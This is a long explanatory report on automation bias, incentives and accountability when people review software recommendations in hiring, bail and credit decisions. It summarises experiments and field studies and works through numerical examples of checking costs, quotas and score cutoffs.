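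Some groups are more prone to automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public in an experiment on AI decision support. The military group was less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated views of AI. The study also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A bank that trains its loan officers to question the software may therefore still have some who ignore it when it is right.

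### Predicting what happens at work

Laboratory results predict the direction of an effect better than its size. They give good reason to expect a busy reviewer to miss some problems the software does not flag and to accept some recommendations that conflict with the file. They do not justify expecting a loan officer to accept 65% of wrong recommendations, because that figure comes from students who were operating a joystick, had gauges that were always correct, and did not answer to a manager.

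The experiments were also short. The simulator trials took little more than an hour in total, while a recruiter may use the same tool for years. People tend to become less careful after long periods without visible failures, and a conspicuous failure can sharply reduce their trust, which then recovers slowly. A recruiter's reliance on the software may therefore change from month to month, which a single session would not reveal.

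Reviewers' trust in software depends heavily on which of its errors they see. Loan officers see bad approvals far more often than mistaken refusals. If seeing errors causes algorithm aversion, officers should come to doubt the software's "accept" recommendations more than its "refuse" ones. Recruiters likewise see how the people they hire perform but not how rejected candidates would have done. A store manager sees both kinds of error within days, as unsold yoghurt or an empty shelf, so has far more occasions to lose confidence in the software.

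## Effort and blame: why checking stops paying

Accepting a recommendation can also be a sensible choice for the reviewer. Checking takes effort and usually confirms what the software proposed, while an override exposes the reviewer to blame if it turns out badly. A recruiter who doesn't especially trust the software may therefore accept nearly everything it recommends.

### When accepting is the rational choice

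Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe someone who sees the software's answer and can either accept it or work out their own. Working it out costs effort λ, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. A correct decision earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. The person does best by accepting if

P(software is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

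Suppose a loan officer who studies a file is right 85% of the time, and the software is right 80% of the time. The officer gains 5 units from a correct decision, loses 5 from a wrong one and spends 1 unit of effort studying a file. Studying adds five percentage points to the chance of being right, which is worth only half a unit, so the officer accepts the software's answer despite being the better judge. The bank may lose far more from a wrong decision than the officer does, and would then prefer the officer to study the file.

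### Dell'Acqua's model

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how a recruiter's checking changes as the software improves. A candidate's quality is either 1 (good) or 0 (poor), and the software gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Scores have the probability density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for poor ones, where a is the software's precision. At a = 1, the score carries no information because every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate. As a rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and poor candidates' near 0.

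The recruiter sees the score and updates the probability that the candidate is good. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can then follow the score or spend effort C to find out the candidate's true quality. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so checking always yields 1 − C. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the updated probability lies between C and 1 − C.

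If C = 0.1, the recruiter checks whenever the probability is between 10% and 90%. At a = 2, the formula reduces to P(good | s) = s, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The recruiter therefore follows the score without checking for the 20% of files that score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Those scores are misleading 5% of the time on average, so the total error rate is 20% × 5% = 1%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

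| Precision (a) | Errors if the software decided alone | Files the recruiter doesn't check | Errors in final decisions | Average checking cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 59% | 1.6% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.02 |

Better software can thus raise the number of errors before lowering it. Between a = 2 and a = 3, the recruiter stops checking about 39 more files in every 100. Each of those files used to carry no risk of error and now carries a small one, and together these risks add more errors than the better software removes. Beyond a = 3, the recruiter is already accepting most files unchecked, so further improvements mainly remove errors. The recruiter saves effort with each improvement and is better off overall.

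For every 100 files, going from a = 2 to a = 3 adds a little over half a mistake and saves 39 checks. To the recruiter, one mistake matters as much as ten checks, but an employer that pays for the checking time is worse off only if a mistake costs it more than about 70 checks do. That seems more likely for mortgages than for a first sift of job applications.

The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which is why useless software leads to perfect decisions in the first row. Dell'Acqua notes that if checking were fallible, accuracy would follow a J shape as the software improved, dipping at first and then rising above its starting point. The same assumption makes algorithm aversion harmless in the model, because a recruiter who underrates the software only checks more often. Real reviewers who distrust good software may replace its answer with a worse one, as many of the forecasters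 studied by Dietvorst and colleagues did.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more favourable result for better AI. In their model, workers divide limited time among projects, so spending less effort on each one lets them complete more. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always increases their total output. It can reduce output only if they overrate it and cut their own effort too far. The two models reach different results partly because Dell'Acqua counts mistakes per file, while Qi and Wang also count the extra work people do with the time they save. A recruitment firm could make slightly more mistakes per application and still find more good candidates.

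In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), more capable AI can lead workers who are poor at spotting its errors to delegate too much, which lowers the quality of their work.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer.

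The recruiters were randomly assigned to receive either no recommendations or recommendations from software that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. They knew roughly how accurate their software was. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice. The main analysis covers the other 32 and includes only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

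One of the two main measures combined correctness with the recruiter's stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. Recruiters with the 75% software scored about 7.4, those with the 85% software 7.2, and those with none 7.1. The difference between the two software groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). On accuracy alone, the group with the 75% software was only one percentage point ahead, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

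The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the weaker software and 19 with the stronger. This only partly fits the model, which predicts that people without any software will put in the most effort. Recruiters without software spent about 20 seconds, much the same as those with the stronger software. The experiment therefore gives little sign that good software made recruiters less careful than they would have been on their own. The weaker software seems to have slowed them down, perhaps because they took the warning about its mistakes seriously.

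The weaker software mainly benefited recruiters with more experience in the field, who were less accurate than novices when the software was perfect. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters relying more on their own judgment, which helps only when the software makes mistakes.

### Collins's reply

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) compares the recruiters with the software working alone. The table gives his reading of the accuracy results, along with added rows from Dell'Acqua's estimates, including one for the perfect software.

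| | No software | Weaker software | Stronger software | Perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone: correct | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiter's decisions: correct | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Agreement rate | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

On these figures, recruiters did not improve the weaker software's results and made the stronger software's results about 11 points worse. Collins concludes that they intervened too much and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. This policy is discussed in the section on design.

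The agreement rates support his diagnosis. Recruiters with the stronger software overrode about 26% of its recommendations. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74%, so roughly seven in ten of those overrides must have been wrong. With the weaker software, about half of the overrides were right. Even recruiters who knew their software was almost always correct overrode about 15% of its recommendations.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the stronger software as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker as performing "well" and making "some". The wording could have affected recruiters as much as the percentages did. He is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

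His comparison is less decisive for ordinary hiring. In the experiment, recruiters were told to ignore everything except mathematical ability, which a test had already measured. Employers usually want several qualities at once, and a recruiter may have information that the software lacks, such as a candidate's explanation of a career gap.

People can put in less effort without giving the software more weight. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants put in too little effort, trying less hard when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. A recruiter who skims a CV and then overrides the software on a hunch makes both mistakes.

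### Paying people to check

If reviewers defer because checking isn't worth the effort, paying them to check should make them defer less. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the software's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or go to another screen to choose their own.

One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had worked the answer out themselves. A third also earned 3p, but could get a 6p bonus for their own correct answers on images where the software's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

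Participants in the first group accepted the software's answer without attempting their own on 51% of images. That share fell to 13% with the general bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Overall accuracy was similar across the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. But the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images that people tend to identify better than the software.

The general bonus also encouraged people to fake independent work. They often chose to solve an image themselves, then submitted the answer the software had already given them. The rate was 45% with the bonus and 17% without it. Some of these matches were genuine agreement, but participants also admitted faking work for the money. An employer that rewards recruiters for opening files may likewise get more opened files without more scrutiny.

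Paying reviewers for correct decisions also becomes more expensive as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a check at £1, a check always catches an error, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct final decision. If the software is wrong on 10% of files, checking raises the chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £10 to make checking worthwhile. If the software is wrong on 1% of files, the bonus must be at least £100. The employer has to pay this on nearly every file, since most decisions will be correct whether or not anyone checks.

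Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that a firm may rationally choose less reliable software, or accept occasional failures, to avoid the cost of keeping people vigilant. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the software's accuracy improves. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

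Penalties for missed errors might cost the employer less than bonuses, but they work only if someone discovers the errors, and mistaken refusals are rarely discovered.

### Quotas and time per case

For a reviewer on a fixed salary, the main drawback of checking a file is that it leaves less time for the others. Suppose a recruiter has four hours to deal with 200 applications. Confirming a recommendation takes 20 seconds, and reading an application properly takes five minutes. Whatever the recruiter thinks of the software, they can read at most 37 applications and must confirm the recommendations on the other 163. If the employer doubles the load to 400, the recruiter can read only 22, and the share read properly falls from about 19% to 6%.

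In Dell'Acqua's model, a heavier workload raises the cost of checking, C. At a = 2, doubling C from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the share of unchecked files from 20% to 40% and raises the error rate from 1% to 4%, a much larger increase than better software caused in the earlier example. An employer that buys more accurate software and then raises everyone's quota could therefore lose more from the higher quota than from complacency about the software.

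The experimental evidence on time pressure comes mainly from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates with AI, they switched from their own view to the AI's on whether the share was above 25%. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy overall.

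Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that their estimates moved significantly closer to its advice when they were short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports greater reliance under time pressure, and suggests that this made wrong advice more harmful. But good advice may have prevented mistakes that hurried pathologists would have made alone, which could explain why overall accuracy held up.

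None of these experiments changed a recruiter's or loan officer's quota, so the size of the effect in those jobs is uncertain. Loan officers may also have lending targets, which give them a reason to override refusals (discussed in the section on credit).

### Who gets the blame

Suppose lending software recommends refusing an applicant, a loan officer approves the loan anyway, and the borrower stops paying. The bank's records show that the officer overrode a warning. If the software had recommended approval, the officer could have used the recommendation as an excuse. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) cites evidence that people put less blame for a bad outcome on someone who had a justifiable reason for the decision, and a recommendation can provide one.

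The extra personal penalty for a failed override in McLaughlin and Spiess's model can come from the employer's procedures, for example if departing from a recommendation triggers an audit, or from the public. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

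Albright's main evidence comes from Kentucky, where a court officer described each new case to a judge by phone. The officer could mention whether a risk tool rated the defendant low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, while the tool's calculations stayed the same. Albright used about 131,000 cases from before and after the change to test two explanations of how recommendations work.

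The new law made a recommendation for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but not for those rated high risk. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for the low and moderate group, from 31%, relative to the high-risk group. Judges already had the ratings before the law, so new information about risk would not explain the change. The increase is consistent with the recommendation also protecting judges from blame, which would make them more lenient towards the defendants it covered.

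Some of that increase could have come from the ratings themselves, since the law also required officers to mention them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, an increase of 30–40% on a baseline of 16%. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, and a judge would have learned little about them from a "low" rating.

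Saving effort is an unlikely explanation, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Fear of blame fits the results better, but the court records don't measure it directly. The recommendation also stated what the legislature wanted, and judges may have treated it that way. In the current abstract, Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing what judges stand to lose from certain decisions. A state law probably also protects a judge from blame better than a software supplier's score protects a recruiter.

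The Kentucky recommendations encouraged judges to take a risk. Fear of blame pulls reviewers towards whatever the software recommends, so it does not necessarily make them cautious. A loan officer with doubts about an applicant may approve the loan because the software recommended it.

Blame does not stop people from overriding recommendations, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Employers that only make overriding safer may therefore get more overrides but not better decisions.

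Fear of blame can also make checking less worthwhile, because a check has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose a loan officer will override a "refuse" recommendation only if nearly certain that the applicant will repay. Half an hour with the file might reduce the estimated risk of default from 25% to 15%, but the officer would still refuse, so there is no reason to check. Giving this officer more time per file would probably change few decisions unless the bank also changed how it treats overrides that go wrong.

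## Hiring: who gets seen and who gets chosen

Software often determines which applications a recruiter sees, and the recruiter can check only those. It may also have produced the job's requirements, the interview questions and the summary that the hiring manager reads at the end. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys of American HR professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for HR tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

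### From job description to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages: designing the job, sourcing candidates, screening them, interviewing them and making an offer. Software can decide something at each stage before a reviewer looks at any individual candidate.

At the design stage, a manager describes the vacancy and someone turns the description into a list of requirements. If a language model drafts the list, it may add one that the manager never mentioned, such as a degree. The application form then includes the question "Do you have a degree?", and the system rejects everyone who answers no, even though nobody considered whether the job requires one.

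Sourcing means finding people who have not applied, usually by searching a database. The order of the results matters because recruiters don't read the whole list. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers (2026) found in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that recruiters there see an average of 106 candidates per vacancy and contact 23.

Screening usually combines eligibility questions with a ranking. The questions cover fixed conditions, such as the right to work or a driving licence, and don't require AI. The ranking compares the remaining CVs with the advert. Employers tend to automate these early stages, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and they agreed to improve their practices.

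It is often unclear what a ranking measures. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn against treating different predictions as one "match score". A system might estimate whether someone meets the job's requirements, or whether they would reply to a recruiter's message. Many systems also learn from recruiters' past clicks, which reflect who appeared on the screen as well as who was suitable. Such a system may keep ranking a certain kind of candidate low because recruiters rarely saw these candidates and so rarely clicked on them.

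Software can supply interview questions, a scoring rubric (a list of qualities with marks for each) and a summary of the answers, and it can also conduct the interview. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes an experiment in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, a voice AI or a choice between the two. People assessed every applicant and made every hiring decision, so the voice AI recommended nobody, but its questions affected what the assessors learned.

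Human judgment is easiest to see at the offer stage, when a manager chooses among a few finalists. But even a manager who ignores every score is choosing from a list that the earlier stages produced.

### An example: 500 applicants, 25 opened

Suppose 500 people apply for one job. An eligibility question removes 100 of them, and software ranks the other 400. The recruiter opens the top 25 applications and picks eight people to interview, and the manager hires one. The employer has a good reason to work this way, because at five minutes each, reading all 500 applications would take about 42 hours, and reading 25 takes about two.

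The recruiter made a real selection, turning down 17 of the 25 top-ranked applicants. If a place in the top 25 counts as a recommendation to advance, the recruiter agreed with the software on only 8 of the 25 files they opened, or 32%. But the software also in effect recommended rejecting the other 475 applicants, and all of them were rejected without the recruiter opening their files. Across all 500 applicants, the agreement rate is 483 out of 500, or 97%. The recruiter can therefore truthfully claim to overrule the software often, even though no person read most of the CVs.

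The files a recruiter opens also make the ranking look better than it is. Suppose 50 of the 500 applicants deserve an interview, and 15 of them are in the top 25, the only files the recruiter opens. The recruiter finds that 60% of these applicants are good, compared with 10% of the whole pool, and reasonably concludes that the software works. Nobody sees the other 35 suitable applicants. A spot check would not look alarming either, because 25 files picked at random from the remaining 475 would include only about two of them.

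The employer loses little, because it wanted to interview only eight people and had 15 good ones to choose from. The applicants lose more, especially if the 35 have something in common that the ranking penalises.

Applicants could be ranked lower because they wrote their own CVs. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became widespread. When the models evaluated the CVs, most preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If an applicant's own CV had a 5% chance of reaching the top 25, a version written by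 the employer's model would have a 6–8% chance. A recruiter reading the top 25 would have no way of noticing this. Simple remedies, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV, reduced the preference by 17–63%, and newer models may behave differently.

Some rejected applicants have gone to court over screening software, as in Mobley v. Workday, which the section on law covers.

### Recruiters who felt in control

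Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in recruitment. They overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions. One called herself "the deciding factor", and a director of recruitment said his team didn't use AI for "real decisions".

Their accounts of their work were less clear-cut. The same director had Gemini, Google's AI model, transcribe his conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and scoring rubrics, which his team barely edited. The team once ranked candidates with a generated rubric without noticing that its seventh item should not have been there. Another recruiter used an internal tool to filter applicants and did not feel she had to double-check whom it removed. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went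 back to the transcripts.

Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" because it sets up the decision without appearing to make it. The recruiters saw each task as clerical. But if a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the hiring manager can make an omission error and reject that candidate.

One senior recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, whom she moved to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did what she told it to. Writing the instructions is a form of control, but she would have to look at some of the candidates the agent rejected to know whether it follows them as she intended.

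Many participants had not freely chosen to use AI. One company had made it a corporate goal to raise productivity with AI, and several recruiters described a flood of applications that candidates had written, or even submitted, with AI. These recruiters responded by filtering more, and they became suspicious of polished CVs. One treated a perfect match with the advert as a "yellow flag". Combined with the findings of Xu and colleagues, this suggests that a ranking model can move an AI-written CV to the top, where the recruiter opens it and distrusts it, while a plainer CV from an equally good applicant stays unopened.

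The recruiters' own judgments were not always careful. Some said they relied on gut instinct and on whether a candidate suited the company's culture, partly because they thought AI could not judge this. Surati and colleagues warn that such judgments can reintroduce bias. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Recruiters who never learn to write a rubric themselves will probably also be worse at spotting a bad one.

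The interviews show where software enters the process, but not how many hiring decisions it changed. The researchers found most of their volunteers by contacting 560 people, relied on what participants remembered, and did not watch them work. They also could not see whom the same recruiters would have hired without AI.

### What people do with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment with 528 participants, which tested what happens when an AI's recommendations favour one racial group.

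In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. A separate panel rated all four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate lacked the right experience and served as an attention check. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled race. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, half of them low-paid and half well-paid.

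Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the majority was white. Participants had no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice included one white and one non-white candidate. Moderately biased advice matched the strength of the preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models, and severely biased advice included only candidates from one group. The bias followed common stereotypes for some participants and reversed them for others.

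The table gives the estimated share of choices with a white majority, from 1,526 scenarios.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

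People chose the groups about equally often with no advice or neutral advice, and the differences between those two conditions could easily be due to chance. For well-paid jobs, reversing the severely biased recommendations changed the probability of a white majority from 90% to 9%, an influence of 0.81. For low-paid jobs, the influence was 0.71. The results for moderate bias point the same way but are less certain, because three of the eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

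Participants who thought poorly of the software were only partly protected from its influence. For well-paid jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices substantially towards non-white candidates when the advice severely favoured those candidates. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but shifted by about 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have failed to recognise bias that didn't fit a familiar stereotype. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its results are tentative.

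The participants were members of an online panel who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and most had little or no hiring experience. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, gives the mistaken impression that they were professional recruiters. Professionals may resist more, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they overrode about a quarter of the stronger software's recommendations.

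A more important limit is that the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could save some effort by following the software's advice without choosing worse candidates. It was reasonable to think "these four are much the same, so I'll take the ones it suggests." The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would choose a clearly weaker applicant because the software recommended them.

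Near-ties are common in hiring, though. The recruiter in the earlier example had 15 suitable people for eight interview places, and a small nudge could determine which seven missed out. Each choice would be easy to defend, but a year of them could shut out one group almost completely.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test times people as they sort words and pictures, to measure how strongly they link a racial group with high or low status. Taking it first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington summarised this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall on how people matched race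 to type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also report no significant change in how closely participants followed the AI. The test may make recruiters think about stereotypes, but an employer has little reason to expect that it will help them resist a biased ranking.

### Recruiters and software on a Danish job site

Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex recruiters doing their ordinary work and found them less biased than the software. When a recruiter opens a vacancy, the software displays 100 recommended candidates. The recruiter can look through them or go straight to a manual search. Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695.

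The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances. The impact ratio in New York City's bias audits, which the section on audits covers, is a similar measure. The column for software alone shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of its list.

| Women's chance relative to men's | Software alone | Recruiter, list skipped | Recruiter, list consulted |
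|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter saw the candidate | – | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Recruiter contacted the candidate | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Most of the imbalance arose before recruiters chose anyone. When they searched manually, women were 31% less likely than men to appear in the results they saw. Dividing 0.81 by 0.69 suggests that, among the candidates they saw, recruiters contacted women about 17% more often than men. The site hides names, photographs and gender, so recruiters probably weren't simply picking women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention to each CV led to fairer choices. Alternatively, the search engine may have ranked women below equally suitable men, so that the women who did appear were stronger candidates on average.

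The label "recruiter alone" is slightly misleading, because these recruiters still depended on a search engine with keywords and filters. The search engine contained no AI, but it helped determine which candidates they saw.

The recruiters who consulted the software's list contacted the most balanced groups of candidates. For the same vacancies, the top of the list had a ratio of 0.71. The candidates these recruiters contacted from the list were more balanced, at 0.79, and their later searches did better still, at 0.88. This is good evidence that the recruiters did more than pass on the software's recommendations.

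It is less clear that consulting the list made the recruiters themselves fairer. They chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different kinds of vacancy. The software's list was also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it.

A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination either, since it compares women and men across all the CVs online, whether or not they suited the job. But women were under-represented among the candidates contacted within 85% of the 87 job categories, so the pattern was not just due to men and women working in different fields.

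Kaya works for Jobindex, which does not know whom employers eventually hired, so the study provides little evidence about the candidates' quality. The closest evidence is that vacancies with more balanced lists received no fewer positive replies from the people contacted.

### Managers who overruled a job test

The best evidence on the quality of hires comes from Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018). *Discretion in Hiring* studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the colour but could still hire whom they wanted.

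After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, allowing for differences between locations and over time. This mattered to the firms because half of the recruits who left did so within 99 days, after spending their first few weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager went against the test. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who did not get a job. Suppose a manager has ten green and five yellow applicants for five jobs, and hires three greens and two yellows. Each yellow got a job ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. Hiring all five yellows would have produced 50, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 14 out of 50, or 28%. The average in the data was 22%, so these managers did not accept everything the software proposed.

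Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. This finding comes from a comparison of managers at the same location with similar applicants, using data on 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for 6–7% less time. A firm whose managers rarely overruled the test would keep its workers about 15% longer than a firm whose managers often overruled it.

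Hoffman and colleagues tested several other possible explanations. Their data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may reflect green applicants turning the job down. But the result was similar when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants.

Managers might also have known that a particular green applicant was weak. To check this, the researchers looked at better-rated applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. The gap was clearer when managers had hired reds first. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer.

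Workers hired by managers who made many exceptions did not produce noticeably more per hour, so there was no sign that managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. Data on hourly output were available for about a quarter of hires.

These results are averages, so some managers may have had good reasons to overrule the test, and managers weren't randomly assigned to overrule it. The jobs consisted of one repetitive task done alone, which suits a standard test. The managers seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager choosing a senior engineer for a team may know much more that a test would miss.

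### Why these findings can all be true

The information available to each group helps explain why Wilson's participants followed software too readily while Hoffman's managers overruled it too often. The participants had four similar CVs, four minutes and no reason to prefer anyone, so the recommendation was enough to sway them. Hoffman's managers could also draw on their own impressions from interviews. Some of those impressions were informative, and others were probably mistakes or personal preferences. The same manager could easily accept a ranking of 25 similar CVs and then overrule a test score for a candidate they liked.

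The studies also judged decisions by different standards. Kaya and Bogers looked at gender balance, and Hoffman and colleagues looked at how long workers stayed. Software can do well on one and badly on the other. The test in Hoffman's study used answers that had predicted workers' later performance. The Jobindex system learned from candidates' feedback on jobs that recruiters had sent them. Some of that feedback dated from when recruiters could still see names and photographs, so the system may have picked up old imbalances. A recruiter who corrects such an imbalance might still be poor at predicting who will quit. Neither study measured both outcomes, so we don't know how often this happens.

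The studies also differed in whether recruiters could look beyond the candidates they were shown. Recruiters at Jobindex could leave the recommended list and search the whole database, and they made their most balanced choices when they did. Wilson's participants could choose only from the five people presented to them. Surati's interviewees often had the formal power to look further, but had stopped checking the filters and summaries they were given.

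These options matter more than a recruiter's attitude to the software. Suppose half of the 500 applicants in the earlier example are women, but only five of the top 25 are. A recruiter who ignores the order and chooses eight people from the 25 without regard to gender will pick, on average, between one and two women. To interview equal numbers of women and men, the recruiter would have to choose four of the five women and only four of the 20 men. If the ranking has undervalued women, a recruiter may be able to find those it missed, but only with access to the other 475 applications.

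## Credit: cutoffs, overrides and their results

A lender eventually learns whether the people it accepted repaid, so credit records can show better than most hiring records whether reviewers were right to overrule the software. They still don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### From a risk to a refusal

A credit score summarises a borrower's probability of default. "Default" here means failure to repay, not a preset option. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes a scoring model that a consultant built for BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. The model learned from past applications and the repayments that followed. Its inputs included the owner's age, years in business and late payments, as well as ratings of how organised the business seemed and how well the owner understood it. A score can therefore contain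 some soft information (knowledge about a case that is hard to record as data) if someone first turns it into a rating.

Many lenders then convert the risk into points. Suppose a bank gives 600 points to applicants whose odds of repaying are 20 to 1, and adds 20 points each time the odds double:

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds of repaying / 20)

The bank in the earlier example loses four times as much from a bad loan as from refusing a good borrower, so it should lend when the risk of default is 20% or less. That puts its cutoff at 4 to 1 odds of repayment, or about 554 points. An applicant with 555 points has a 19.2% risk and gets the loan, while one with 553 points has a 20.3% risk and is refused, although about four in five people with that score would have repaid.

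If nobody reviews applications that score below 554 points, the score alone determines the outcome. The EU's highest court considered this situation in the SCHUFA judgment (covered in the section on law). If an officer reviews them, the bank has to deal with two kinds of override.

### Overrides on either side of the cutoff

In a low-side override, an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, perhaps because the applicant's missed payments date from a hospital stay. In a high-side override, an officer refuses an applicant who scored above it, perhaps because the employer named on the form has just closed.

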